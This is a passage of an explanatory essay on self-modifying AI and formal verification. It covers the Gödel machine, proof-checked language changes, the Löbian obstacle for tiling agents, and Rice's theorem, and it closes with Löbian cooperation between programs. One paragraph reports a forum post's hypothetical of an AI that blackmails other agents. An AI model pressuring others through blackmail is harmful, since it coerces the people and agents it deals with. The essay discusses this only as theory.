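The initial searcher is also slow. It tries out short programs that generate proofs, and the share of time each program gets shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^34 of the search time. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this slowdown factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, and he hopes that the machine will find a better searcher early on.

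In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) applies the same rule on a small scale by building a programming language whose programs can change how the language itself works. Each change must come with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result, and the proof checker Lean checks the proof. The expression (2 3 4), which applies the number 2 to 3 and 4, originally has no meaning. The system accepts a change that makes it mean 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, because existing results such as (+ 1 2) = 3 stay the same. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result.

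Proposals can come from a language model, since only the checker has to be trustworthy. A program can also change the rules for accepting changes, but that change must pass a similar check one level up. A change can never lower the mean score if the old answers stay the same and arrive just as quickly, and if failing to answer earns the lowest score. The language can therefore keep changing in this way without falling below a threshold it has already met.

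### The Löbian obstacle

A successor will face decisions that its designer did not foresee. If it makes those decisions by finding proofs, its designer has to trust proofs that nobody has found yet. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty with this kind of trust.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if a theory T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory, and reasons like this:

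1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent has to prove the second step in T for actions it has not examined. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents this. It states that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if T already proves S. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance.

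Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The extended theory proves that T does not prove S, which amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Hence T contradicts "S is false", so T proves S.

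An agent that reasons in a theory T could give its successor a weaker theory that T proves sound. But the successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker theory, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

The Löbian obstacle is a different limit from Rice's theorem. It can arise for a single successor, even an exact copy of the agent, whereas Rice's theorem applies only to procedures that must judge infinitely many programs. Despite the obstacle, an agent can use completed runs to confirm that its successor has a mean above 0.8, without trusting any of the successor's proofs.

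Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prefer proofs to tests for certain changes because small risks add up. If each change has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals survive 5,000 changes is less than 1%. Proofs from the same axioms don't have this problem, since they are all correct if the axioms are true. A commenter on their announcement objected that there are very many possible models of a self-improving AI and that work on one of them is unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model at least lets people state precisely what it can't do.

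They found ways around the obstacle for some logical agents, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. They also consider Schmidhuber's rule for switching programs underspecified. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes proof-based agents that can approve similar successors if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, but *Understanding Trust* sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

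### Agents that read each other's code

Many thought experiments in decision theory assume that one agent can read another's source code and work out what it will do. *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Rice's theorem makes this impossible. It gives the example of an AI that blackmails others, and argues that this AI could not determine which decision theory its target uses. Even an exact copy of the target couldn't do so, according to the post, because an agent can't reliably determine its own decision theory either.

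The first reply is that one can still prove things about specific programs. Another mentions the programming languages Idris and Coq, which accept a program only if they can establish, before running it, that it halts. A commenter who co-wrote the CSER response to Alfonseca and colleagues says the post's reasoning would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. That response compares the situation to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

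These replies are right, but a fourth is wrong. According to that reply, Turing's proof can be dismissed because it handicaps the solver by giving it a paradox. But the program in the proof is an ordinary one that either halts or doesn't, and if a solver doesn't determine which, it has failed on that program.

The post has a point that a hostile agent can make itself unreadable by making its decisions depend on whether some unrelated program halts. But its opponent can refuse to deal with any agent it doesn't understand, without working out whether the program halts. This gives agents that want to cooperate a reason to write their code clearly.

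The argument about copies is also weak. Two agents can check whether their program texts are identical. If they are, each knows that the other will act as it does in the same situation, without needing to know what that action will be. A program can therefore safely cooperate with its exact copies in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

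Löb's theorem shows how programs with different texts can cooperate too. Suppose that each of two programs searches for a proof in T that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves S, each program will find its proof and cooperate, so S is true. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem T proves S, and both programs cooperate. A similar result holds when search time is limited, as long as the limit is high enough. Unlike the test for identical texts, this method still works after someone renames a variable in one of the programs.
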